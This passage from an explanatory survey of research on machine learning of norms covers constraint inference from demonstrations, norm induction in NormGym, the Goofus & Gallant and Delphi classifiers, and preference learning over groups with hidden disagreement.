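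How much of this rim the learner finds depends on the cost that the experts minimise. If they minimise distance, a straight path has no shorter alternative, so the learner can infer from it that some cells are safe but never that a cell is unsafe. Human experts also rarely find the lowest-cost path. For recordings from a driving simulator, the researchers therefore treated a path as certainly unsafe only if its cost was below 90 per cent of the human's. Above that, the assumed probability that it was unsafe fell steadily, from one at 90 per cent to zero at 100 per cent.

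The researchers require a known cost because without it, one cannot tell whether a driver turned to avoid something or because that was the best route anyway. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots by language, still infers constraints in this way, from lower-cost paths that the demonstrator did not take.

In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) assume a shape for the unsafe area so that the learner can infer more than its edges. If the learner knows that the area is a single box, evidence about the edges also shows that everything inside them is unsafe. But the designer has to know the maximum number of boxes, because there can always be another one that no demonstration came near.

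### States from which failure is certain

Even with plenty of demonstrations, a learner may find something other than the norm the expert had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who crosses a forest without hitting a tree. To avoid collisions, the driver must also avoid every combination of position and speed from which a collision is inevitable. Someone who avoids only the trees and someone who avoids this larger set drive in exactly the same way, so their demonstrations can't show which norm each one follows. Qadri and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions inverse constraint learning finds the larger set.

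That set depends on the vehicle. Suppose a robot heads straight for a shelf of plates at 2 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 1 metre to stop, so a careful operator never lets it come closer than that at this speed, and the learner infers that closer positions are off limits. A second robot has brakes half as strong and needs 2 metres. At 1.5 metres, the learned constraint still allows the second robot to continue, although it can no longer avoid the plates. A constraint learned from the second robot would keep the first one farther from the shelf than necessary.

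A guest who cannot discuss politics without shouting may avoid the subject at dinner. An observer would learn not to discuss politics, although the norm is only against shouting. A second guest who discusses politics calmly would correct this mistake. Demonstrators with different abilities can therefore help in the same way as demonstrators with different tasks.

The proof assumes exact averages and an expert whose behaviour is as varied as the constraint allows. Such an expert eventually visits everything safe, so whatever it never visits must be forbidden. But with a few dozen real recordings, the learner faces the stove problem again.

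### Constraints with a price

People break some rules when they have a good enough reason. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, give the example of speeding in an emergency. Their program starts from a known reward and uses the maximum-entropy model to learn a penalty to subtract from it. The penalty can attach to a place, an action or a feature such as the colour of a cell.

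Because the reward is known, the penalty has a unit, which the rewards in MORAL lacked. In their grids, a walker loses 4 points for each straight step and 50 for entering a constrained cell, so it should accept a detour of up to twelve extra steps to avoid that cell. If no recorded detour is longer than three steps, the recordings show that the penalty is probably above 12 points but not how far above. A learner can estimate a norm's penalty well only if some demonstrators broke the norm because complying would have lost them more points.

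With 100 demonstrations, the program almost never reported a constraint that did not exist. Glazier and colleagues expect the earlier method by Wu and Lin to make this error more often, because it counts how often people take an action instead of looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the recordings. Glazier and colleagues did not count missed constraints, on the grounds that no learner could find a blocked cell in a corner that no reasonable path goes near. This is a fair way to compare methods, but a missed constraint will matter to an owner who later sends the robot to that corner.

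Penalties on features can transfer to new surroundings. After learning from one grid, the program earned more reward on a rearranged grid and matched the new demonstrations better than a program that started from scratch. A penalty on blue cells, unlike a penalty on the third cell from the left, still applies when the blue cells are elsewhere.

### Inferring rules by watching a community

A program can also start from a list of possible rules and work out which ones a community follows. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, tested this in a simulated orchard. The agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow back more slowly when the nearby river is dirty. Each agent has a territory and a visible role, such as cleaner or farmer. The learner assumes that the other agents pursue their own interests but share one set of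 norms.

The researchers generated 68 candidate rules. Three experienced agents followed five of them, two prohibitions and three obligations. One obligation required cleaners to clean the river when more than 30 per cent of it was dirty. The learner watched for 300 steps and saw every action, but no agent punished another.

For each candidate rule, the learner calculates how probable the others' actions would be if they planned with that rule in mind, so the method takes into account which actions would have been rewarding. Suppose the learner starts with a 5 per cent probability that picking apples in other agents' territory is banned. A passing agent would pick an apple 80 per cent of the time without the ban and 2 per cent of the time with it. Each time an agent walks past without picking one, the odds of the ban rise by a factor of 0.98/0.20 = 4.9. After four such cases the probability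 is about 97 per cent, above the learner's 95 per cent threshold for accepting a rule.

By the end, the learner had accepted 83 per cent of the norms in force, averaged over 13 runs. Earlier methods that learn from sanctions by trial and error needed millions of steps. But only 32 per cent of the rules the learner accepted were in force, which corresponds to about nine false rules out of 13. This share fell with longer observation. It had been 47 per cent after 75 steps, although the learner had found only a quarter of the norms by then.

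Oldenburg and Tan give two reasons for the false rules. Some described what usually happened in the orchard. For example, the learner concluded that nobody may move when more than 55 per cent of the river is dirty, which the others avoided simply by cleaning regularly. Other false rules overlapped with real ones. Anyone who cleans the river whenever it is over 30 per cent dirty also complies with a rule to clean it at 40 per cent. The learner updated its belief in each rule separately, so it counted the same behaviour as evidence for both.

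The learner also missed a real norm, which required farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers often failed to pay because they had to chase the cleaner first. The learner could not distinguish a duty that is hard to fulfil from one that does not exist, so its confidence in this norm averaged only 0.4.

In a further experiment, three learners watched only each other, with no experienced agent among them. They still converged on a set of shared rules, many of which served no purpose. Each learner complied with rules it thought might be in force, and its compliance gave the others evidence that those rules existed.

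### When violations bring sanctions

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the learner more information than ordinary demonstrations do by marking each violation of a norm. The learner is a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar place with five to nine other agents, and it has its own errands to do. One hidden norm applies to everybody. Whenever an agent breaks it, a red cross visible to everyone appears on that agent for one step.

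The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a language model cannot rely on what it has read about manners. They cover where one may go, how or when one may move, how to queue, and who may use which seat or door. After 200 steps, the newcomer's belief about the norm is fixed, and the researchers test it with new starting positions and goals. In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm, so complying always takes extra effort. An attempt counts as a joint success only if the newcomer finishes both errands without breaking the norm.

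Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, did best, with 55.3 per cent joint success overall and 51.3 per cent in places it had not seen before. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 44.0 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rose to 90.7 per cent, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. Human participants reached 88 per cent, but this figure counts only the best performance on each of 25 norms.

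The models improved their beliefs mostly after their own violations, less after those of others, and hardly at all after watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not come near members of another group. It saw other agents do this 173 times without a sanction, but revised the belief only after it received a sanction itself. Like those 173 cases, the cook's fried egg is evidence that the learner was wrong to suspect an act was prohibited.

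To test whether GPT-5.6 Sol could distinguish norms from habits, Li and colleagues took eight norms it had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an additional, irrelevant habit that brought no sanctions either way. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its success remained perfect for six of the eight norms. Without sanctions, it would have had much less evidence for telling the norm from the habit.

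The researchers then tried to train the skill in a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it separately on each of the four families of norms and tested it on 17 norms from those families that it had not seen. Training it only to judge other agents' actions left joint success at 0.0 per cent, and training it only to choose permissible actions raised joint success to 2.0 per cent. Training it to do both raised joint success to 13.7 per cent.

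With three tests per norm, as in the main experiment, 13.7 per cent is only seven successes out of 51. The trained model also completed more of its errands, 44.1 per cent compared with 23.5 per cent before training, which alone would give it more chances of a joint success. Its beliefs still hardly changed when it watched what others did.

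## Norms learned from labelled text

The red crosses in NormGym mark violations as they happen. Labelled text can also cover acts that nobody would want to demonstrate, such as kicking a dog, because the act only has to be described. In this section, labels are verdicts on described acts, not demonstrators' names.

### A comic strip with built-in verdicts

*Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has appeared in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since 1940, shows two characters in the same everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so the character's name labels the behaviour as right or wrong, which most stories leave readers to work out. Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, used the strip to train a classifier that they hoped would complement learning from demonstrations, partly because people find it hard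 to demonstrate *not* doing something.

The dataset uses text from Goofus and Gallant strips published from 1995 to 2017, because manners had changed a great deal since 1940. Pronouns replace the two names, so that a program cannot simply look for the word "Goofus". The dataset contains 1,387 sentences. Everything Gallant does is labelled "normative", and everything Goofus does is labelled "non-normative".

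Frazier and colleagues trained several programs on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half. The most accurate was BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. Training on the strip raised its accuracy from 61.4 to 90.8 per cent. Twenty people who labelled sentences from the strip agreed with the strip's labels 81.8 per cent of the time, but BERT had the advantage of having seen nearly 700 labelled examples from it. BERT probably learned how the strip's writers phrase things as well as what they approve of.

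A better test is whether the classifier works on other stories. Frazier and colleagues used *Plotto*, a 1928 book of ready-made plots for writers, and fan-written summaries of science fiction series and films. Five crowd workers labelled each event. For *Plotto*, Frazier and colleagues asked the workers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, but surprising behaviour, such as a stranger paying off your debts, is not always wrong.

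The table shows accuracy in per cent. XLNet is another language model that the researchers trained in the same way. The first row follows from the precision and recall figures in the paper.

| | *Plotto* | Science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the more common label | about 74 | about 63 |
| BERT, trained only on the strip | 74.1 | 65.0 |
| XLNet, trained only on the strip | 54.3 | 73.1 |
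| BERT, with further training on the new stories | 83.8 | 87.4 |

On *Plotto*, BERT did no better than a program that gave every event the same label. It did find just over half of the events with the rarer label, but about half of the events it gave that label were mislabelled. XLNet did clearly better than the constant label on science fiction but much worse on *Plotto*. Someone with no labels for the new stories could not have known which of the two models to use. Training on the strip gave the classifier a starting point, but it needed labels from the new stories to become reliable.

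Even these results exclude the difficult cases, because Frazier and colleagues removed events on which the crowd workers disagreed. They kept a *Plotto* event if at most one of the five workers dissented, and a science fiction event only if all five agreed. This removed 38 per cent of the events in the first collection and 44 per cent in the second. Some of the remaining events may be more controversial than they look. If a population is evenly split over an act, five people chosen at random will produce at most one dissenter 37.5 per cent of the time.

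### Adding the verdict to a task

In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used the classifier to influence what a program does. They call the classifier a normative prior, whereas Peschl uses the term for what a robot learns from behaviour. Their programs play text games, in which a player reads a description of a room and chooses from a list of commands. The classifier takes a sentence describing each command as input and gives it two scores, N for "normative" and U for "non-normative".

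The researchers tried three ways of combining these scores with the game's task reward:

- GG-pos multiplies the task reward by N.
- GG-mix multiplies the task reward by N − U, so an action that the classifier considers non-normative can turn a gain into a loss.
- GG-shaped leaves the reward alone. Before the program chooses a command, it multiplies its own score for each command by N − U.

The first two multiply the task reward by the classifier's rating, so an action that earns no task reward scores zero, however highly the classifier rates it. For example, a post office clerk who earns points only for stamping forms would get nothing for helping a customer. GG-shaped avoids this problem because it changes the choice of action directly.

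Suppose a superhero's program gives a score of 2 to shooting a robber and 1 to persuading him to surrender. The program turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, as in the maximum-entropy model, so it shoots 73 per cent of the time. If N − U is −0.5 for shooting and 0.5 for persuading, multiplying each score by N − U gives −1 and 0.5, and the program shoots only 18 per cent of the time.

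But the original probabilities depend only on the difference between the original scores, so scores of −1 and −2 also mean that the program shoots 73 per cent of the time. The same multiplication changes them to 0.5 and −1, and the program then shoots 82 per cent of the time. As printed, the formula therefore works as intended only if the program's scores are positive. Adding N − U to each score would avoid this problem.

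### Three text games

Al Nahian and colleagues designed three games that differ in how much good behaviour hinders the task. They trained each program five times per game and compared the three variants with a program trained only on the task reward.

In Playground World, a child gets ready for a sports match by putting on the right gear and joining a team meeting. The child can also help teammates or interrupt them, but neither is necessary. All the programs learned to earn the full task reward. GG-pos and GG-shaped took normative actions about 40 per cent of the time, while the program without a classifier learned that these were unnecessary. The multiplication doesn't explain why GG-pos took so many normative actions, because those actions earned no task reward.

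In Superhero World, a program can stop a bank robbery quickly, by beating an informant and shooting the robbers, or more slowly, by doing the informant a favour and persuading the robbers to surrender. The program without a classifier usually took the quick way. GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the slow one, and all of them still earned the full task reward. GG-shaped also usually took the slow way, but less consistently.

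In Clerk World, a post office clerk has to find and stamp forms. Each time the clerk helps or talks to a customer or coworker, a random form stops earning points. GG-pos and GG-mix learned to help almost nobody. By the researchers' measure, GG-shaped was two to six times as normative throughout training, but it earned about 40 per cent of the highest task score they observed.

Al Nahian and colleagues note that task reward fell later in training without an increase in normative actions. The classifier's scores may help explain this. The table gives its average confidence in each verdict for some of the commands.

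| Command | Normative | Non-normative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 | 0.127 |
| Aid somebody | 0.360 | 0.250 | 0.110 |
| Stamp a form | 0.361 | 0.271 | 0.090 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | 0.035 |
| Prompt the robbers to surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | 0.015 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

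The classifier rated walking south as the worst of these actions. A clerk has to walk around to find the forms, so GG-shaped may have lost points partly because the classifier discouraged walking. The classifier also rated annoying teammates almost as highly as helping them, and shooting the robbers slightly higher than getting them to surrender. It did rate asking the informant 0.039 higher than beating him, so the good results in Superhero World may come more from how the agent treated the informant than from how it treated the robbers.

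The measure of normative behaviour is another reason for caution. In Playground World and Clerk World, it counts every available action as normative unless the action belongs to the shortest solution or makes the player fail. Taken literally, this would count annoying a teammate as normative, so the 40 per cent in Playground World may include some behaviour that is not normative by Gallant's standards.

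### The same act in other words

The classifier judges sentences, so somebody has to describe the program's actions in words. Al Nahian and colleagues asked 50 crowd workers to do this, because they worried that their own descriptions might favour the results they wanted. They kept three descriptions of each command, and the game picked one at random each time. The workers sometimes added details, as in this description of eating a carrot: "He ate the carrot but it was gross."

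To measure the effect of wording, Al Nahian and colleagues trained GG-mix in Superhero World separately on three sets of descriptions, keeping the acts and their consequences the same. With two of the sets, it strongly preferred the normative actions. With the third, it mixed normative and non-normative ones because the classifier mislabelled some descriptions. The researchers think changing descriptions also explain why GG-shaped behaved inconsistently in this game, since an act's rank could change from one step to the next.

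A robot that learned norms from labelled text would need another program to describe what it is about to do, and a flattering description could lead the classifier to accept a bad act. A demonstrator's recording avoids this problem because it contains the act itself. The classifier also labels each sentence without its context, although "He took the money" can describe a theft or a cashier at work, depending on what happened before.

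### A thousand times as many judgements

Delphi is a classifier of the same general kind, trained on about 1,200 times as many examples. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on 1.67 million judgements of everyday situations. A user types in a situation, such as ignoring a phone call from a friend, and Delphi returns a short verdict, such as "it's rude". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published a journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025.

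The judgements come from existing collections. For the largest, crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about 104,000 situations from online forums, an advice column and short stories. One rule is that running the blender at 5am is rude. Jiang and colleagues turned these rules into about 1.45 million training examples by rephrasing them as questions, adding details of the situation, or reversing the rule so that the correct answer became "no". The full set of 1.67 million examples therefore contains far fewer separate human judgements.

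Delphi's headline accuracy of 92.8 per cent is the share of its written answers that crowd workers judged plausible, by majority vote among three workers per answer. When Delphi classified situations as good, bad, or up to the individual, it matched the existing label 80.4 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 93.5 per cent when the researchers merged "good" and "up to the individual", so most of the errors were confusions between those two classes.

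Jiang and colleagues compare the 92.8 per cent with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, an earlier language model from OpenAI. But the 60.2 per cent averages automatic scores for choosing a label, not people's ratings of written answers. When GPT-3 was given 30 examples first and people rated its answers, it scored 82.8 per cent. Training on moral judgements therefore helped by about ten percentage points rather than more than thirty. The journal version adds GPT-4, which scored 79.5 per cent without examples.

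Delphi's verdicts can change sensibly with context. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing it to save a child as okay, and killing it to please a child as wrong. On 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test this, Delphi scored 88.7 per cent, while GPT-3's best score was 75.4 per cent.

But irrelevant details can also change its verdicts. It labels practising drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It labels torturing a cat in secret cruel, but doing it "if others don't see it" okay. Members of the public found similar inconsistencies within days of the online demo's release. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes a user who asked about spending money on Christmas presents for one's own children. The model labelled spending $15 million okay but $15 billion wasteful.

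Jiang and colleagues later tried to correct such mistakes with explicit rules. In the journal version, a second program looks for the verdict that best fits both Delphi's answers to several versions of a question and the verdicts of rules such as "do not kill", which come from the philosopher Bernard Gert. This made Delphi 3.7 per cent more accurate on morally charged trick questions and 2.0 per cent less accurate on its usual test. The rules make the system easier to inspect, but they also require the researchers to choose some of the norms themselves, which they had wanted to avoid as far as possible.

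### What happened to the disagreements

One of the collections used to train Delphi deliberately excludes divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Otherwise, Jiang and colleagues left the crowd workers' judgements unchanged. An improved version, Delphi+, also learned from 78,131 questions that users had typed into the demo. At least three people judged each question, and the researchers kept conflicting answers as separate examples.

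Keeping conflicting answers in the data doesn't mean that users see them. Training makes the model's answers resemble the crowd workers' by minimising

−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

where sₙ is the nth situation, jₙ is a crowd worker's judgement of it, and p is the probability that the model gives to that judgement. If 60 people call an act rude and 40 call it fine, the best fit is a probability of 0.6 for "rude" and 0.4 for "fine". If the program then prints the most probable answer, the user sees "it's rude", exactly as if 99 out of 100 people had said so.

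The model also doesn't learn who gave which answer. The 40 people who call the act fine could be scattered through the population or could be nearly all the members of a minority for whom the act is normal. Unlike labelled demonstrations, Delphi's training examples contain nothing a program could use to distinguish these cases.

### The dispute over Delphi

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object in principle to producing moral judgements this way. They accept that a good model could imitate the answers of the people who supplied its data, but in the source datasets that describe those people, the great majority identify as white and American. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of the critique, points out that the name Delphi, after the ancient oracle, suggests more than such a model can deliver.

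Talat and colleagues mainly argue that describing a norm is different from issuing one. "Most people in this survey think it is rude" is a description, but "It's rude" is a judgement about how people ought to behave, so a program that prints it isn't neutral, whatever its makers intended. They add that averaging works only for some questions. The average of many guesses at the weight of an ox can come close to the truth, because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral opinions have no comparable answer to check against, and averaging them tends to favour the status quo. Prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in some parts of Europe, so a model could learn it as common sense.

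They also argue that moral views improve through debate, as attitudes to slavery and homosexuality did. People can ask a neighbour they disagree with for reasons, but no particular person is answerable for Delphi's verdicts, and making Delphi more accurate would not change that.

Jiang and colleagues reply in the revised preprint that they only describe what people believe. They compare Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. They accept that their data exclude some views and say that no system trained on many people's judgements could represent every viewpoint at once.

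The comparison with a survey only partly answers the criticism. Delphi's verdicts don't show whom the researchers asked or how many people gave each answer, as a survey report would. The comparison is also weaker when people use Delphi to control another system. Jiang and colleagues used it to choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and others have used it to keep programs from taking harmful actions in text games. In these uses, the verdict determines what the other program does, as the comic-strip classifier did for the superhero, and no longer describes anybody's opinion.

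The journal version is more explicit about whose opinions these are. It describes Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants, and the people behind its data as mainly educated, white crowd workers. It also states that Delphi is not ready to guide people's everyday moral decisions. This makes the claim more accurate, but Delphi still answers a user's question with "it's rude" rather than "educated white Americans would probably call it rude".

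One of the researchers' own tests illustrates how easily a verdict can mix description with judgement. The researchers paired 38 human rights with 213 groups of people and checked whether Delphi agreed that each group has each right. It disagreed in 1.3 per cent of cases, most often for poor and homeless people. When they changed "have the right" to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect how poor people fare in practice rather than a judgement that they deserve fewer rights, and a user can't tell which from a single verdict.

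### Norms in other countries

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on greeting people with a kiss on the cheek. Its answers were "normal" for France and "rude" for Vietnam, which fit local customs even though the training data came mostly from Americans. But its answer for Qatar was "okay", which the researchers count as a mistake. It also labelled eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where people consider it unclean. The journal version adds that Delphi's judgements match those of people from some cultures less well, including people from non-English-speaking countries.

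These examples show that adding a country's name to the question can change the verdict, but they are too few to show how often the new verdict is right. Measuring that would require people in each country to judge the same acts, with enough people to measure disagreement within each country. Otherwise, researchers might wrongly assume that people in the same country agree. The useful test cases are acts that the countries judge differently. A model trained only on Americans' judgments could match people everywhere on acts such as stealing from a friend, so its success on those would prove little.

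Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting judgements from particular countries or languages and comparing what the resulting models have in common. This would restore some of the benefits of labelled demonstrations, with countries in place of individual experts. Al Nahian and colleagues expect that a society could train a classifier on its own stories, though they note that suitable collections are rare.

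### What each kind of label reveals

Verdicts can show whether something demonstrators never do is actually wrong, which recordings of their behaviour cannot. A single sentence saying that delivering packages is acceptable would have shown that the Delivery experts' neglect of that job was not a norm. Goofus provides hundreds of examples of what to avoid, while a learner that sees only Gallant has to guess which of the things he never does are wrong.

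But a verdict reveals little about how much a norm matters. Delphi's data put rudeness and cruelty in the same "bad" class, although its written answers distinguish them. A courier's detour around a vase at least shows how much trouble she will take to protect it. Verdicts also record what people approve of, which is not always how they act.

The larger difference is when somebody decides what counts as shared. Peschl left his experts' disagreement for the owner to settle later. The editors of *Highlights* had settled every question before Frazier and colleagues trained their classifier, and the crowd workers' disagreements about *Plotto* never reached the test. Choosing demonstrators also means choosing whose norms count, but each recording keeps its demonstrator's name, so others can check whether the demonstrators agreed. With the comic strip, the only way to get a different answer is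 to choose a different source. Both papers on the comic-strip classifier also warn that somebody could swap its labels and use the same method to train a program to behave like Goofus.

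## Many people whose disagreements are not labelled

A delivery robot that works for a whole city affects thousands of residents. Peschl could train one reward for the helper and another for the cleaner because there were only two of them and each supplied 1,000 recordings. Most residents will answer a few questions at most, and possibly nobody will know which of them agree. The simplest solution is to pool everybody's answers and fit a single reward to them, as chatbot developers commonly do with people's ratings.

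### What pooled answers add up to

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what such a pooled reward represents. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who gave the answer, their income, or the instructions they received.

Suppose residents can choose what the robot does when it has no other work. Sixty per cent rank helping people first, cleaning up litter second and watering plants third. The other 40 per cent rank cleaning first, watering second and helping third. The program receives only anonymous answers to questions that compare two jobs, and each pair comes up equally often. The table shows how often residents choose the job on the left.

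| | Against helping | Against cleaning | Against watering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Cleaning | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Watering | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Cleaning has the highest total, so it gets the highest learned reward, although 60 per cent of residents prefer helping to cleaning. The totals are a form of Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited answers, the Bradley-Terry model always puts the options in this order. (They use averages instead of totals, which doesn't affect the order.)

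This happens because the program raises a job's score if the job wins more often in the data than the model predicts, and lowers it if the job wins less often. At the best fit, each job's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In the Bradley-Terry model, a job with more total wins must have a higher score, so cleaning ends up above helping. The best-fitting scores here are 0 for cleaning, −0.31 for helping and −1.55 for watering. With these scores, the model predicts that 42 per cent of residents prefer helping to cleaning, but 60 per cent actually do.

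Including watering as an option changes the result, although nobody ranks it first. If the program had asked only about helping and cleaning, helping would have won by 60 to 40. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the ranking, and so can residents who misreport their preferences. If the 60 per cent who prefer helping falsely put cleaning last, the totals become 1.2 for helping, 1.0 for watering and 0.8 for cleaning, so helping wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this incentive to misreport, which is well known in voting theory.

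A high pooled score is therefore not evidence of consensus. Cleaning wins 70 per cent of its comparisons, although most residents would rather have the robot do something else. A low score is also not evidence that everybody avoids a task. Watering has by far the lowest score, yet 40 per cent of residents prefer it to helping.

Comparisons also leave out how much an outcome matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including this information lowers the benefit by 1 point for each of the 80 per cent who don't need it and raises it by 10 points for each of the others. The average benefit rises by 1.2 points per student, but students prefer the answer without the information in 80 per cent of comparisons,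 so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons alone, however many there are. The pooled ranking matches the average if hidden influences affect every option in the same random way, but that condition fails here because the grants matter far more to one group than to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and they do not conclude that strong feelings should always win.

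### Detecting disagreement without names

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each option a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the program learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option, and the model is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the normal distribution function from the warehouse example. If people's answers about an option conflict more than its mean can explain, a larger σ fits them better.

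Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters judged half of the comparisons by how helpful and honest the answers were, and the other half by how harmless they were. The program received no labels showing which standard the raters had used. The text of the answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the program learned only from the helpfulness half, and 77 per cent when it learned only from the harmlessness half. When it learned from both halves together, the figure fell to 53 per cent, which indicated that something hidden was influencing the ratings.

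Using the low end of each range of scores can also make the method more cautious. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1 per cent of the time. A version of the new method that learns a probability for each step on a scale did so 32.1 per cent of the time with its mean scores, but only 13.4 per cent with the lowest 1 per cent of each range. Its accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness stayed at 66.2 per cent, slightly below the ordinary reward's 68.2 per cent.

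The lowest scores are a better guide to what a robot should avoid. Suppose one job has a mean score of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest 1 per cent of scores fall below about −0.8 for the first job and 0.5 for the second. The second job is less popular on average, but hardly anybody strongly objects to it, so a cautious robot would choose it.

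However, this protects against what *somebody* rejects, like the veto in Delivery, and does not identify what all residents avoid. A wide range also doesn't show who objects, or whether there are opposing groups at all, because residents who find a choice difficult and answer inconsistently produce a wide range too.

### Linking each person's answers

A program can distinguish a divided population from an undecided one only if its data show which answers come from the same person. Suppose every resident chooses once between helping and cleaning, and once between helping and watering. In the example, a resident who chooses helping in one comparison also chooses it in the other, so the two answers always match. If residents instead decided each answer by a separate toss of a coin that favours helping 60 per cent of the time, the answers would match in only 52 per cent of cases. The anonymous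 totals for helping would be the same in both populations. Labelling each resident's answers with a pseudonym is enough to tell the populations apart, and nobody has to know the groups beforehand.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a method, called SVSL-P, that uses linked answers to find groups. It learns one reward for each value, such as safety or comfort, and a set of weights for each group of people:

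R_group(s, a) = w₁ · R₁(s, a) + w₂ · R₂(s, a) + … + w_m · R_m(s, a)

R₁ to R_m are the rewards for the m values, and a group's weights are positive and add up to 1. Each learned reward here belongs to a value and is the same for everybody, so groups differ only in their weights. In MORAL, by contrast, each learned reward belongs to an expert.

People compare pairs of trajectories in two ways. They judge them on a single value, for example which car journey was safer, and the program uses everybody's answers to learn what "safe" means in terms of behaviour. They also say which trajectory they prefer overall, which shows how they weigh safety against comfort and other values.

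Three measures guide the learning. *Coherence* is the share of answers about single values that the shared rewards reproduce. *Representativeness* is the share of people's overall preferences that their group's weights reproduce. *Conciseness* is the share of pairs on which the two most similar groups disagree, so it is low if two groups are nearly the same. The program aims for the highest possible coherence and, subject to that, tries to minimise

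(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

Suppose two groups reproduce 97 per cent of residents' preferences and disagree with each other on 30 per cent of pairs. The formula gives 0.03/1.30, or about 0.023. Splitting one group in two raises representativeness to 98 per cent, but the two halves disagree on only 1 per cent of pairs. The result falls to 0.02/1.01, or about 0.020, so the program selects three groups even though two of them hardly differ. If the formula divided by conciseness alone, as a more standard measure does, the results would be 0.1 for two groups and 2 for three, and the program would select two. The researchers chose their version to put representativeness first, and because conciseness is likely to reach zero. The number of groups the program finds in a society therefore depends partly on this choice of formula.

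### The algorithm and its tests

SVSL-P starts with a fixed set of comparisons. It fits the value rewards, the weights and the groups to them until coherence for every value and representativeness are all at least 85 per cent. It then repeats four steps:

1. The robot practises with the weights of a randomly chosen group, and the program records what it does.
2. At regular intervals, the program shows pairs of these recordings to a random selection of people and asks both kinds of questions.
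3. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best reproduce their answers, then adjusts the weights and the value rewards to fit the answers better.
4. It improves a single policy that takes the weights as an input, so the robot can act on behalf of any group.

The alternation in step 3 resembles how Shah and colleagues sorted their shuffled trajectories. In SVSL-P, however, each answer is labelled with the person who gave it, so the program has to infer only the groups.

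Both tests used simulated people. In the first, a firefighter in a burning building can act on two values: "professionalism", which means following firefighters' best practice, and "proximity", which means saving lives above all else. The 15 simulated people had five different sets of weights for these values. In the second test, a car has to reach its destination, respect pedestrians and avoid bumpy roads, which stand for achievement, safety and comfort. This test had 28 simulated people with 14 sets of weights. Each person had 100 comparisons for every value and 100 overall preferences for training, and the same number for testing.

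They compared SVSL-P with two other methods. SVSL, its predecessor, forms groups from the fixed comparisons and collects no further answers. PbMORL collects answers during training but does not look for groups, so the researchers assigned each simulated person to the closest match among evenly spaced sets of weights. The table gives averages over ten runs. The last column shows how far the groups' policies fell short of the best available policy at the weights where the shortfall was largest.

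| | Groups found | Coherence | Representativeness | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firefighter (5 sets of weights)** | | | | |
| SVSL | 2 | 86% | 91.5% | 46.7 |
| PbMORL | 2–4 | 89% | 92.2% | 1.2 |
| SVSL-P | 4–5 | 96% | 96.8% | 0.2 |
| **Car (14 sets of weights)** | | | | |
| SVSL | 1–5 | 70% | 77.1% | 18.6 |
| PbMORL | 5–9 | 76% | 89.0% | 1.8 |
| SVSL-P | 4–6 | 84% | 90.8% | 1.5 |

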